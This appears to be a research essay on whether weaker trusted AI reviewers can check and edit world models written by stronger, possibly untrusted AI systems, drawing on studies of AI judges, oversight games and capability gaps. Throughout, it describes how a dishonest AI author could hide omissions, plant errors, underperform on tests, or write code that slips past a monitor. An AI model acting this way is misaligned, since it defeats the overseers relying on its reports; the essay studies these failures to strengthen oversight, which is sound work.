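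The models in that test are now old, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words, a simple rule, and a proposed list of the words that satisfied it. Some lists were correct, some contained two wrong words, and some lacked two right ones. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong words, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists. It caught 64% of the missing words, but proposed adding words to 54% of the correct lists. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate was 30 percentage points for wrong words but only 9 for missing ones, and the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

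A reviewer can also find more omissions simply by proposing more additions. On a harder task with synonyms, a model with 72 billion parameters recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but it also suggested an average of more than five unsupported additions per correct list. A reviewer that demands every conceivable mechanism would similarly make its useful findings hard to pick out.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created 500 pairs of clinical notes, with one sound note and one containing a single planted error in each pair. AI judges read the transcript of each consultation and rated the notes. Across eight designs, they ranked the sound note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes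 did not make the judges usable.

Detection improved when the judges first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. In one version, an AI model made the list without access to the note, and the system flagged any note that lacked a critical fact. This version caught 24.6% of faulty notes, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. A judge given the same procedure in a single prompt caught 36.9%, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%, but only when it had room to reason at length.

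In a smaller test, giving judges a list but still asking for one overall score raised the share of omission pairs they ranked correctly only from 57% to 63%. Requiring a verdict on every fact raised it to 79%. A reviewer of a world model should therefore mark each mechanism on its list as present or absent before it gives any general opinion. Even so, the judges still missed most of the faulty notes, and they had a transcript that contained every fact they needed, whereas no document lists everything that can affect a tank or an epidemic.

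Tests on scientific papers are closer to reviewing a world model, because the reviewer has to judge methods and assumptions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One was a deleted statement that all measures had been reported, and no system raised the possibility of unreported measures. Several different reviewers can therefore catch more errors than one, but they can all miss the same omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

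In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve AI reviewers. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly false, although objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. The benchmark excluded problems such as missing controls, so these catch rates mostly apply to errors that a reviewer can point to in the text.

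Detailed instructions helped the weaker reviewers most. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors and GPT-5.5 caught 60%. With 978 lines of instructions, Gemini caught 37%, while GPT-5.5 barely changed. The long instructions also led Claude Code, a coding agent, to write 21 multi-line scripts to check calculations. It wrote none after the short request.

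Other studies also suggest that reviewers find more errors when asked to look for them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two older models for verification raised the share of 145 known errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of 29 real errors in equations and proofs when asked for a detailed error report.

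None of these studies used world models or an author that was trying to hide something. They support giving a weak reviewer specific questions, but they don't show what share of missing mechanisms it would find.

### How banks and engineers review models they did not build

Banks use models to estimate things like loan losses, and they have independent staff or outside firms validate them. In April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this work (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is not binding and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

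The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Validators examine whether the design and assumptions are sound, compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. The guidance also mentions comparing alternative assumptions, as in the sensitivity test, and benchmarking against other models, as with the cruder model.

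A bank may buy a model from a vendor that keeps its code and data secret. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the model's design, data and performance, and compare its results with real outcomes. Reviewers of AI-written world models have one advantage over the bank, since they can read and run all of the code.

Engineers also validate simulators before relying on them, by establishing that a simulator is accurate enough for a declared use and stating the conditions in which it applies. But Oefinger and colleagues point out that these procedures assume there is an independent truth to compare the simulator with, such as measurements or well-tested physics.

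The comparison with a weaker AI reviewer fails because the bank guidance relies on validators who understand the subject well enough to challenge the developers, while a trusted model may know less than the frontier model whose work it reviews. The trusted model may also lack independence, because it may share the frontier model's blind spots.

Banks can also correct their models after seeing which borrowers repay and which default. A safety proof may lack such feedback. The guidance says that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and it suggests limiting a model's use and continuing to monitor it. These measures are less reassuring when the first outcome that contradicts the model could be a disaster. The guidance also doesn't describe how to review a model whose developer is trying to deceive the validator. It excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel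 and rapidly evolving", and the AIs that write and review a world model would both be such systems.

### Mechanisms the reviewer does not know

One objection is that a reviewer can't list a mechanism it has never heard of. Chen and colleagues show that even a reviewer that perfectly judges every item it names can't certify that a set is complete without a "coverage certificate", such as a trusted count of how many items there should be.

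One reply is that developers can make the author declare and justify every assumption, including those it makes by leaving something out. A dishonest author could skip the awkward ones, but software can generate much of the list from the world model itself. The epidemic model has three groups, so there are six possible moves between them:

| Move | Real process | In the simplest model? |
|---|---|---|
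| S to I | Infection | Yes |
| I to R | Recovery with immunity | Yes |
| R to S | Loss of immunity | No |
| S to R | Vaccination | No |
| I to S | Recovery without immunity | No |
| R to I | Relapse | No |

The author has to give evidence for each "No". The reviewer no longer has to think of waning immunity, because the third row lists it, and only has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A model with n groups has n(n − 1) possible moves between them, so ten groups would need 90 entries, which is tedious but feasible for an AI author and an AI reviewer.

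A declaration is only useful if the code matches it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, built software to check this for one widely used physics simulator. It extracts the equations and starting conditions from an AI-written simulation and compares them, term by term, with a declared list. When three language models could only use error messages to correct their work, 39% to 40% of 220 tasks ended with a simulation that ran but did not match the intended physics closely enough. With feedback from the comparison, this fell to between 28% and 31%. In practice, a language model writes the declared list from the user's request, so the software would not detect that a term is missing if both the list and the code omit it.

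A dishonest author could also invent a reason for a "No", such as that studies have shown immunity to be lifelong. But the reviewer can check that specific claim in sources the author doesn't control. If the author doesn't give adequate evidence for an assumption, it should fail review even if the reviewer can't show it is false. Developers can then reject the world model or replace the doubtful assumption with a more cautious one.

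A more basic limitation is that the generated list covers only moves between groups the author chose to include, so it would not include a second strain of the infection or animals that carry it. Conservation can reveal that something is missing before anyone knows what. Suppose that, over a dry week, 200 litres entered the tank, 150 left through the valve and the volume in the tank rose by 30. The other 20 litres are unaccounted for, so a reviewer can tell that the model lacks an exit without knowing about evaporation.

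Statistical methods can sometimes suggest the form of a missing mechanism. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) removed the interaction between predators and prey from a standard population model, then used noisy measurements to search for equations that could replace it. The search often recovered the form of the interaction, though usually not its exact strength. Such methods can't recover a mechanism that had no detectable effect on the data.

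The reviewer can also estimate how strong an unknown mechanism would have to be to change the conclusion. If infections last ten days, keeping 1% of people infected requires new infections equal to 0.1% of the population every day. In the long run, at least that many people must also become susceptible each day, whether they lose immunity or meet a new strain. The reviewer can look for evidence that fewer people become susceptible without listing every possible cause. This works because the model counts people, and new infections can only come from people who are susceptible. In a model of a national economy, the reviewer would have no such limit, because confidence can disappear suddenly and isn't conserved.

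## What if the weaker model edits the world model as well as reviewing it?

A reviewer that doubts an assumption can return the world model to its author or change the assumption directly. Changing it is a form of trusted editing, and it prevents the untrusted author from choosing the replacement. For example, if the reviewer doubts that at most 4 litres flow into the water tank each minute, it can change the assumed maximum to 10 and run the verifier again.

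### Four kinds of edit

Some edits take far less knowledge than writing the model did. The table lists four, starting with the smallest change.

| Edit | Example for the tank | What the editor must understand | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen an uncertainty range | Raise the maximum inflow from 4 litres a minute to 10 | What the number measures, and a limit that the true value won't exceed | Predictions become vaguer, but the structure stays |
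| Replace a component with a sound over-approximation | Replace a detailed model of the drain with "an open drain passes between 3 and 6 litres a minute" | What enters and leaves the component and the limits on each, but not how it works | The model no longer predicts when or why the drain runs slowly |
| Remove a component the editor can't justify | Delete an overflow pipe that isn't on the building plans | How the component affects everything else | Whatever the component predicted correctly |
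| Rewrite a component | Calculate the inflow from roof area and rainfall | The mechanism itself, perhaps as well as the author does | Whatever the author knew about that part and the editor doesn't |

Widening a range and over-approximating a component can both add behaviours to the model without removing any. If the tank never overflows in the edited model, it never overflows in the original either, so an edit of this kind can't make an unsafe controller pass. A mistaken edit can at worst make a good controller fail. An ordinary program can compare two small models to confirm that an edit only added behaviours, and a proof checker can do the same for larger models if an AI supplies the proof. Developers could therefore let a fairly weak AI make such edits freely, except when the specification requires something to remain possible, as with the invented hand valve.

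The author's model may still not cover everything the real tank can do after the editor adds behaviours to it. Suppose the editor always doubles the author's maximums. An author that knows this can enter 4 litres for a true maximum inflow of 9, and the edited figure of 8 will still be too low. The editor should base its limit on evidence, such as the roof area and the heaviest recorded rain, rather than add a margin to the author's number.

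Widening also needs care when a model uses probabilities. Suppose leaves block the drain on days with 2 to 4 millimetres of rain, because heavier rain washes them away. The author treats every amount from 0 to 4 millimetres as equally likely, so the model predicts a blockage on half of all days. If the editor stretches the range to 10 millimetres and still treats every amount as equally likely, the predicted share falls to a fifth, and the tank looks safer. To be cautious, the editor has to allow a set of possible probabilities, and the verifier has to use the worst of them.

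Removing a component can hide a real hazard. Deleting the overflow pipe only makes the proof harder, because without it the tank in the model can only get fuller. But suppose the author included a sewer that pushes water back up the drain in heavy storms. An editor that has never heard of this happening might delete the sewer, and the proof would no longer cover that hazard. A weak editor will tend to remove what it doesn't recognise, which may be what only the stronger author knew. The editor could instead keep the doubtful component as an option and require the proof to hold with it and without it. The work grows quickly, since ten doubtful components make 1,024 combinations.

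Rewriting is the hardest kind of edit for the editor, but it can be practical when the editor can name the mechanism. In Aguilar Martín's board game, for example, language models coded the missing rule correctly once someone stated it. The developers can also keep the author's version alongside the editor's and require the proof to hold in both. The conclusion is then right if either version allows everything the real tank can do.

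An editor can even allow for causes that nobody has named by adding an extra inflow of unknown origin. The tank proof still holds with up to 2 litres a minute on top of the author's 4. This margin would not cover a completely blocked drain, which removes all 6 litres a minute of drainage.

### Two backup pumps

Suppose the engineers install two backup pumps in case the drain blocks. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time when needed. The specification requires the probability that both fail together to be at most 0.001.

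The author's world model multiplies the two probabilities:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This is a tenth of the limit, so the proof succeeds. But multiplying is only correct if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump failing doesn't change the probability that the other fails. This assumption may appear in the program only as a multiplication sign.

The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

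If every failure comes from a power cable that the pumps share, the pumps always fail together. The chance of both failing is then 0.01, ten times the limit. It can't be higher, because the pumps can't fail together more often than one of them fails. An editor that removes the independence assumption without replacing it has to use this figure, and the proof fails.

The editor needs almost no knowledge of pumps to make this edit. It only has to realise that two machines in the same building might share a cable, a maintenance crew or a flood. But the edit makes the world model much less accurate. Adding a third pump, or even a tenth, wouldn't improve the worst case, in which one event disables them all.

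A less drastic edit gives the shared causes a number. Let β be the share of each pump's failures that come from a cause that disables both, and suppose that the remaining failures are independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. For these pumps,

P(both fail) = 0.01β + (0.01 × (1 − β))²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both pumps fail | Within the limit of 0.001? |
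|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 9% | 0.00098 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.0021 | No |
| 100% | 0.01 | No |

At a share of 5%, common causes contribute 0.0005 and independent failures about 0.00009. The total reaches the limit at a share of about 9.2%. The edit has therefore turned an unwritten assumption into a question that records might answer, namely whether fewer than about 9% of pump failures have a common cause.

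The general formula gives an even simpler version that doesn't depend on the beta-factor model. The specification holds if the second pump fails at most one time in ten when the first has failed. If the first pump had failed 29 times on record and the second had started every time, the engineers could be 95% confident that this condition is met. At one failure per 100 starts, 29 failures take about 2,900 starts. One site testing its pumps weekly would need 56 years, but 100 similar sites could collect the data in about seven months.

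Routine tests may still give the wrong answer, because a flood that disables both pumps is unlikely to happen during a test. The engineers could look for records of real emergencies, or give the pumps separate power supplies and mount them at different heights. Either way, they now know what they need to find out, which they couldn't tell from the author's figure of 0.0001.

In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad, the guaranteed safe AI paper's lead author, recommends infra-Bayesianism for this sort of caution. This mathematical framework represents a belief as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The edited pump model is a small example, since it allows every relationship between the two pumps in which each fails 1% of the time.

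### Human behaviour the editor can't predict

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They therefore suggest listing what people might do and proving safety for every case. This approach, called nondeterminism, doesn't require estimating how likely each action is.

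Suppose an operator can hold the tank's valve shut with a manual switch. A timer releases the switch after five minutes and then disables it for ten. The inflow is at most 4 litres a minute, as in the author's original model, and the controller opens the valve when the level is above 90 litres.

The author's world model predicts that operators always let go within a minute. The level can reach 94 litres before the controller reacts and 98 after a minute with the valve held shut, so the proof succeeds. The editor cannot tell whether the prediction is right. How long operators hold on might depend on training, tiredness or what the AI system has told them.

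So the editor replaces the prediction with a set: in any minute when the switch works, the operator may hold it or not. Now the valve can stay shut for five minutes, which adds 20 litres to the 94, and the tank overflows at 100. The engineers can fix this by lowering the controller's threshold from 90 to 76 litres:

1. The level can reach 80 litres before the valve opens.
2. Five minutes with the valve held shut bring it to at most 100.
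3. During the next ten minutes the switch doesn't work. The open valve lowers the level by at least 2 litres a minute, so it is back to 80 or below before anyone can use the switch again.

The new proof covers careless operators, malicious ones, and even those the AI system has deceived. The editor needed to know how the timer works, which it can test, but didn't need to know any psychology. The drawback is that the controller now starts draining the tank earlier, when it holds 14 litres less than before.

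This worked because the timer limits what an operator can do. If the set also included someone filling the tank with a fire hose, no threshold would be low enough, and the verifier would have to reject every controller.

### Can too much caution make the model useless?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a question about Dalrymple's plans. Suppose someone just wants a screen that reliably shows which Python program is running on a computer. An AI agent might tamper with the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw the defenders don't yet know about. Roger asked whether the world model would have to include every possible zero-day, or whether all the hardware and software would need formal verification. The alternative he saw was a conservative world model that quickly outputs "maybe a zero-day" when the agent does anything unfamiliar.

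In the forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, another commenter used Roger's example to raise an objection. If the world model can't distinguish code that exploits a zero-day from safe code, caution doesn't help, because the model has to block all code. If it can distinguish them, it probably needs nearly as much intelligence as the AI system it guards against. The commenter argued that most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all well, and that being conservative adds little to it. This would weaken the case for a weak editor, whose main strength is that it can be cautious about what it doesn't understand.

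Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives a partial answer: a world model can and should include its own uncertainty. The verifier takes that uncertainty into account, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This keeps the guarantee from being overstated, but it doesn't make the model useful. Suppose one program in 1,000 is dangerous and the world model can't distinguish the dangerous programs from the safe ones. It correctly gives every program a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the specification permits a risk of 1 in 10,000, no program can run. If it permits 1 in 100, every program can run, including the dangerous ones.

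Even a crude ability to tell dangerous programs from safe ones changes this a great deal. If a check flags 99% of dangerous programs and 10% of safe ones, only about 1 in 90,000 unflagged programs is dangerous, so about 90% of programs can run under the stricter limit. Such a check might require much less ability than finding zero-days. But the calculation assumes that the dangerous programs are a random sample. An AI system that understands the check can write dangerous code that it misses, and then most of the objection still applies.

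Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper, replied in the discussion that the world model doesn't have to predict as well as the AI system does. It only needs to predict the variables that matter to the specification, for the outputs the system might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Skalse suggests that properties like "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might not need a very detailed model either.

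The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that conventional tools can already check bridges and some software, so the interesting cases are those that only a new world model would make checkable. In those cases, the variables that matter for safety may depend on almost anything, and predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. Skalse accepts that some specifications would need a very capable world model, but expects that for others the model could leave out a huge amount. One possible example is a detailed model of the human body, which could be used to check whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow, even if it lacked much of the knowledge of the AI that designed the chemical. Skalse thinks such models need "narrow but deep" abilities, unlike an early language model such as GPT-3, whose abilities were wide but shallow.

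Skalse also argues that a system can be cautious about a million possible models and still act, because people can be nearly certain of part of a description when they are very unsure of the whole. Someone who picks a random building has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing its floor plan, but can be almost sure that it has a door and a roof. Uncertainty about the floor plan doesn't affect a proof that depends only on the door and the roof. The tank proof similarly depends on the maximum inflow and not on when it will rain.

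However, Skalse's defence does not fully carry over to an untrusted author. In the same discussion, Skalse assumes that the world model won't turn treacherous and that only the AI system under verification might. When an untrusted AI has written the world model, somebody first has to establish that this assumption holds. To do that, the editor may need to know quite a lot about the parts that matter, even if there are few of them.

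Dalrymple, writing as davidad, says the approach is most likely to fail through paralysis, in which the AI system is so cautious that it does nothing. He argues that some valuable and ambitious tasks could avoid this, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or permanently altering existing structures. The robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script. He also thinks that verifiers can compute sound probability bounds in finite time, but that the bounds may not be tight enough.

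The script matters because caution about human behaviour limits an AI system's usefulness the most. Wei Dai, replying to davidad, asked how a world model that is deeply uncertain about human decisions could stop an AI system from spreading propaganda and still let it do its job. Almost anything the system does will affect people in ways nobody can foresee, so the model has to permit some of these effects and forbid others. A robot limited to 20 approved sentences avoids much of this difficulty, but a general-purpose chatbot can't, because persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary conversation.

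The objection is therefore strongest for the general-purpose systems that raise the most concern in the paper, and weakest for narrow machines. An editor can be cautious without losing much when something like a timer or a roof limits how bad things can get. When harmful and harmless actions look the same to the editor, it has no such limit to use and needs the knowledge to tell them apart.

### The editor's own mistakes

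A weaker model that edits can also damage a sound world model, just as several language models in tests by Hwang and colleagues made new errors when asked to look again.

Contradictions are especially dangerous because they can make a proof succeed. Suppose the editor adds a rule that at least 5 litres a minute flow into the tank during a storm, but leaves the author's maximum of 4 unchanged. No inflow satisfies both rules, so the model has no next state in a storm. The verifier then finds no way for the tank to overflow during a storm and certifies the controller. A simple program can catch this mistake by checking that every state the model can reach has at least one next state.

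Cautious edits can also build up. If a calculation multiplies 20 estimates together and the editor raises each of them by 10%, the result is 6.7 times as large. Each change looks modest, but together they may block a safe system. Developers can find the edits responsible by undoing them one at a time and rerunning the verifier. To make this possible, the editor has to record each change separately, with its reason.

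Every edit invalidates the old proof, so the verifier has to run again, as do the tests on held-out data. A model that gives a range of water levels passes such a test if the recorded level falls inside the range. Widening the range therefore can't cause a new failure, but removing or rewriting a component can. Developers could accept widening edits automatically, once a program has confirmed that they only add behaviours, and send removals and rewrites to a second reviewer. The editor is a poor judge of its own rewrites because it would probably repeat any misunderstanding that caused an error.

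An edit can also change how the AI system behaves. With its threshold at 76 litres, the tank's controller now opens the valve at levels where it used to stay shut. If the world model ignores valve wear, that omission may now matter more, so the reviewer has to recheck parts of the model that nobody edited.

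## How large a capability gap can review tolerate?

Reviewing and editing both get harder as the author becomes more capable relative to the reviewer. If developers knew how quickly the difficulty grows, they could work out how capable an author a given reviewer can handle. Two experiments have varied the gap systematically, but they used exam questions and games, so they provide only indirect evidence about world models. Some studies closer to world models varied only the reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues, for instance, tested twelve AI reviewers on errors that the researchers had planted, so the results don't show how well reviewers catch errors made by a more capable author.

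### How to measure the gap

The simplest measure of a capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on a benchmark, but a score depends on the test's setup as well as on the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. A reviewer that scored 60% would seem to be about 3 points behind in the first case and about 40 in the second.

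This test is closer than most to the author's job, because GPT-6 Astra turned the environments into compact symbolic world models. To measure the gap, developers should test the author with the best software they can find and the reviewer with the software it will use in practice.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure ability by results against opponents. If the stronger side is d points ahead, the weaker side's chance of winning is

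P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

| Gap in points | Chance that the weaker side wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference between two sides divides the weaker side's odds of winning by ten. But a rating measures performance only in the kind of contest it came from. Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking of language models, is based on which of two answers people prefer. A language model could have a high rating there and still overlook a blocked drain in a world model of a water tank.

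High general scores don't guarantee skill at a particular job either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

The most useful measure is therefore skill at the task itself. Developers could test an author on systems whose correct models they already know, and measure the share of its world models that have no serious faults. For a reviewer, they could measure the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate, since any reviewer can catch more faults by rejecting more models. An untrusted author might perform below its ability on such a test, so developers should treat its score as a minimum estimate of its skill.

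### Stronger authors make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models as both authors and reviewers. The models answered 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The researchers measured each model's ability by its share of correct answers over 64 attempts at each problem. Every model then reviewed a sample of answers from all 15 without seeing the correct answers, and had to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

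The catch rate fell steeply as the author model's ability rose. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the reviewers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every author model had answered wrongly at least once, so strong models failing on harder problems can't explain the fall.

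The Elo formula gives a sense of the size of this change. If each wrong answer is a contest that the reviewer wins by rejecting it, the reviewer's odds fell from 68:32 to 17:83, which is about a tenth of what they were. That is equivalent to the author gaining roughly 400 points at this task. (The comparison ignores false alarms.)

Weak authors' wrong answers were often easy to spot because they contained contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes, or no final answer. Stronger authors made fewer of these errors. They were more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the rest of the answer was consistent.

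The same could happen with the water tank. A weak author might write in a comment that the valve drains 6 litres a minute but enter 60 in the code, and a careful reader would notice the mismatch. A strong author that forgot about storms would base the maximum inflow, the example runs and the explanation on steady rain, so a reader looking for inconsistencies would find none.

False alarms, by contrast, depended mainly on how hard the problem was. The reviewers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to one of the harder problems, it had made a mistake in its own solution 39% of the time. False alarms became slightly rarer as authors became stronger, but the reviewers also accepted more of the stronger authors' wrong answers, so the drop did not mean they were judging better.

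### When a stronger reviewer doesn't help

One obvious remedy is a more capable reviewer. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this helps by using balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for a reviewer that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. On problems of medium difficulty, it rose steadily with the reviewer's own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 0.65. Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% of one group of hard problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they were almost equally good as reviewers. The researchers think even the best models in the study weren't good enough at these problems for their extra ability to matter. A far more capable reviewer might do better.

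Some reviewers did worse than guessing on hard questions with only three possible answers. Suppose a reviewer always gets the question wrong and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It rejects every correct answer, so its false alarm rate is 100%. When the author is also wrong, each has picked one of the two wrong answers, and their picks differ half the time, so the reviewer's catch rate is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.25. A reviewer that builds its own world model and rejects any other model that disagrees with its own has the same weakness, unless it first checks which of the two is wrong.

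Being able to solve a problem wasn't enough to review solutions to it well. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both answered correctly nearly every time, but their balanced accuracy as reviewers differed by about 0.1. Finding a subtle mistake in somebody else's reasoning seems to need an additional skill.

The researchers also used reviewers to filter answers, keeping only those the reviewer accepted. With strong authors, filtering improved accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, whether the reviewer was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Reviewers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easier problems, but they also caught fewer errors from strong authors than from weak ones.

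All of these models are now far behind the frontier, so the exact catch rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. But the explanation for the fall doesn't depend on a particular generation of models, only on better authors making fewer careless mistakes.

### Is a weaker author safer?

Fewer errors can get through review even when the catch rate falls, provided the author makes fewer errors to begin with. If a weak author is wrong 50% of the time and the reviewer catches 68% of its errors, 16 of every 100 answers are wrong and pass review. If a strong author is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches only 17% of its errors, about 8 of every 100 are wrong and pass, so the strong author's work is still safer to use.

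This comparison depends on the author's honesty. An untrusted author might choose to be wrong in the cases that matter. The low rate of honest errors would then offer no protection, and the developers would be relying on the 17%.

A less capable model could write the world model instead. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering helped most with weak to medium authors, whose errors the reviewer could recognise. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. An older model paired with a reviewer that can recognise its mistakes may therefore produce world models almost as good as a frontier model's, and the review would be more useful. This only works if the older model can write an adequate world model, which is doubtful for something like a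 national economy.

### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop the first. They gave each model two ratings for every game, one for each role, and compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

They expected skill at any game to follow a curve with two plateaus. If g is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

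E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂

When a model's general ability is below g₁, it is too weak to play properly, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as possible.

The first test used a simple counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win by answering each of the opponent's moves with one that makes the two add up to 5. The strongest language models found this strategy, and further gains in general ability then did not improve their play. The results roughly followed the expected curve.

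On the upper plateau, the reviewer already does a check perfectly, as a program that compares units does, so the author's lead on that check makes no difference. Developers can therefore widen the gap that review tolerates by breaking the review into tasks the reviewer has mastered. On the lower plateau, the reviewer doesn't understand the subject at all, and using a slightly stronger model won't help.

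Engels and colleagues then ran four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
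| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge that picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the others.

The table uses the gap in general ability, whereas the Elo formula uses the gap in skill at the game, so the table's lower figures are not the 9% that the formula gives for a gap of 400 points. For example, if the game favours the overseer by 200 points and each point of general ability adds one point of skill, a general gap of 400 becomes a gap of 200 at the game, and the overseer wins a single contest 24% of the time.

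The estimates also describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model helps to align a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead in general ability and the game favours the overseer by 400:

| Steps | Gap at the game in each step | Success in each step | Success overall |
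|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | −240 | 80% | 33% |

Dividing the gap into steps helps here, but even the best plan fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues show that a single step is best if the game doesn't favour the overseer at all. The table of four games gives results for the best number of steps for each game. A developer with one trusted reviewer and one frontier author has only a single contest, and can't use intermediate steps unless it is willing to trust a series of stronger models.

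The games differed in how much each side gained from general ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, which is most like reviewing a world model, ability helped the side that planted faults more than the side that looked for them, because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Reviewers were no less likely to notice a working fault when a stronger model had written it.

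That last result is more encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' findings, but the two may not conflict. In the code game, models added a fault to an existing program, so the rest of the program didn't depend on it, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a strong author's whole solution followed from its mistake. A world model built around a false assumption is more like the solutions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their planted faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and that they simulated deception by instructing the models to deceive.

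### Judgement without a right answer

A reviewer of a world model often has to judge whether an assumption is reasonable, which is less clear-cut than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar kind of judgement by asking language models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was highly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

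The language models did much worse, scoring between 41% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's result is only just better than guessing. Baig and colleagues warn that this margin also makes the models hard to rank.

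A capability gap can't explain these results, because many of the models were newer and generally more capable than the one that wrote the proposals. For judgements of this kind, a reviewer as capable as the author might still be unreliable, so a small gap isn't enough reason to expect review to work.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When the researchers removed the question from pairs that shared one, the models improved by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A reviewer of world models could similarly approve a model that fits the developers' request and overlook what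 the developers forgot to mention.

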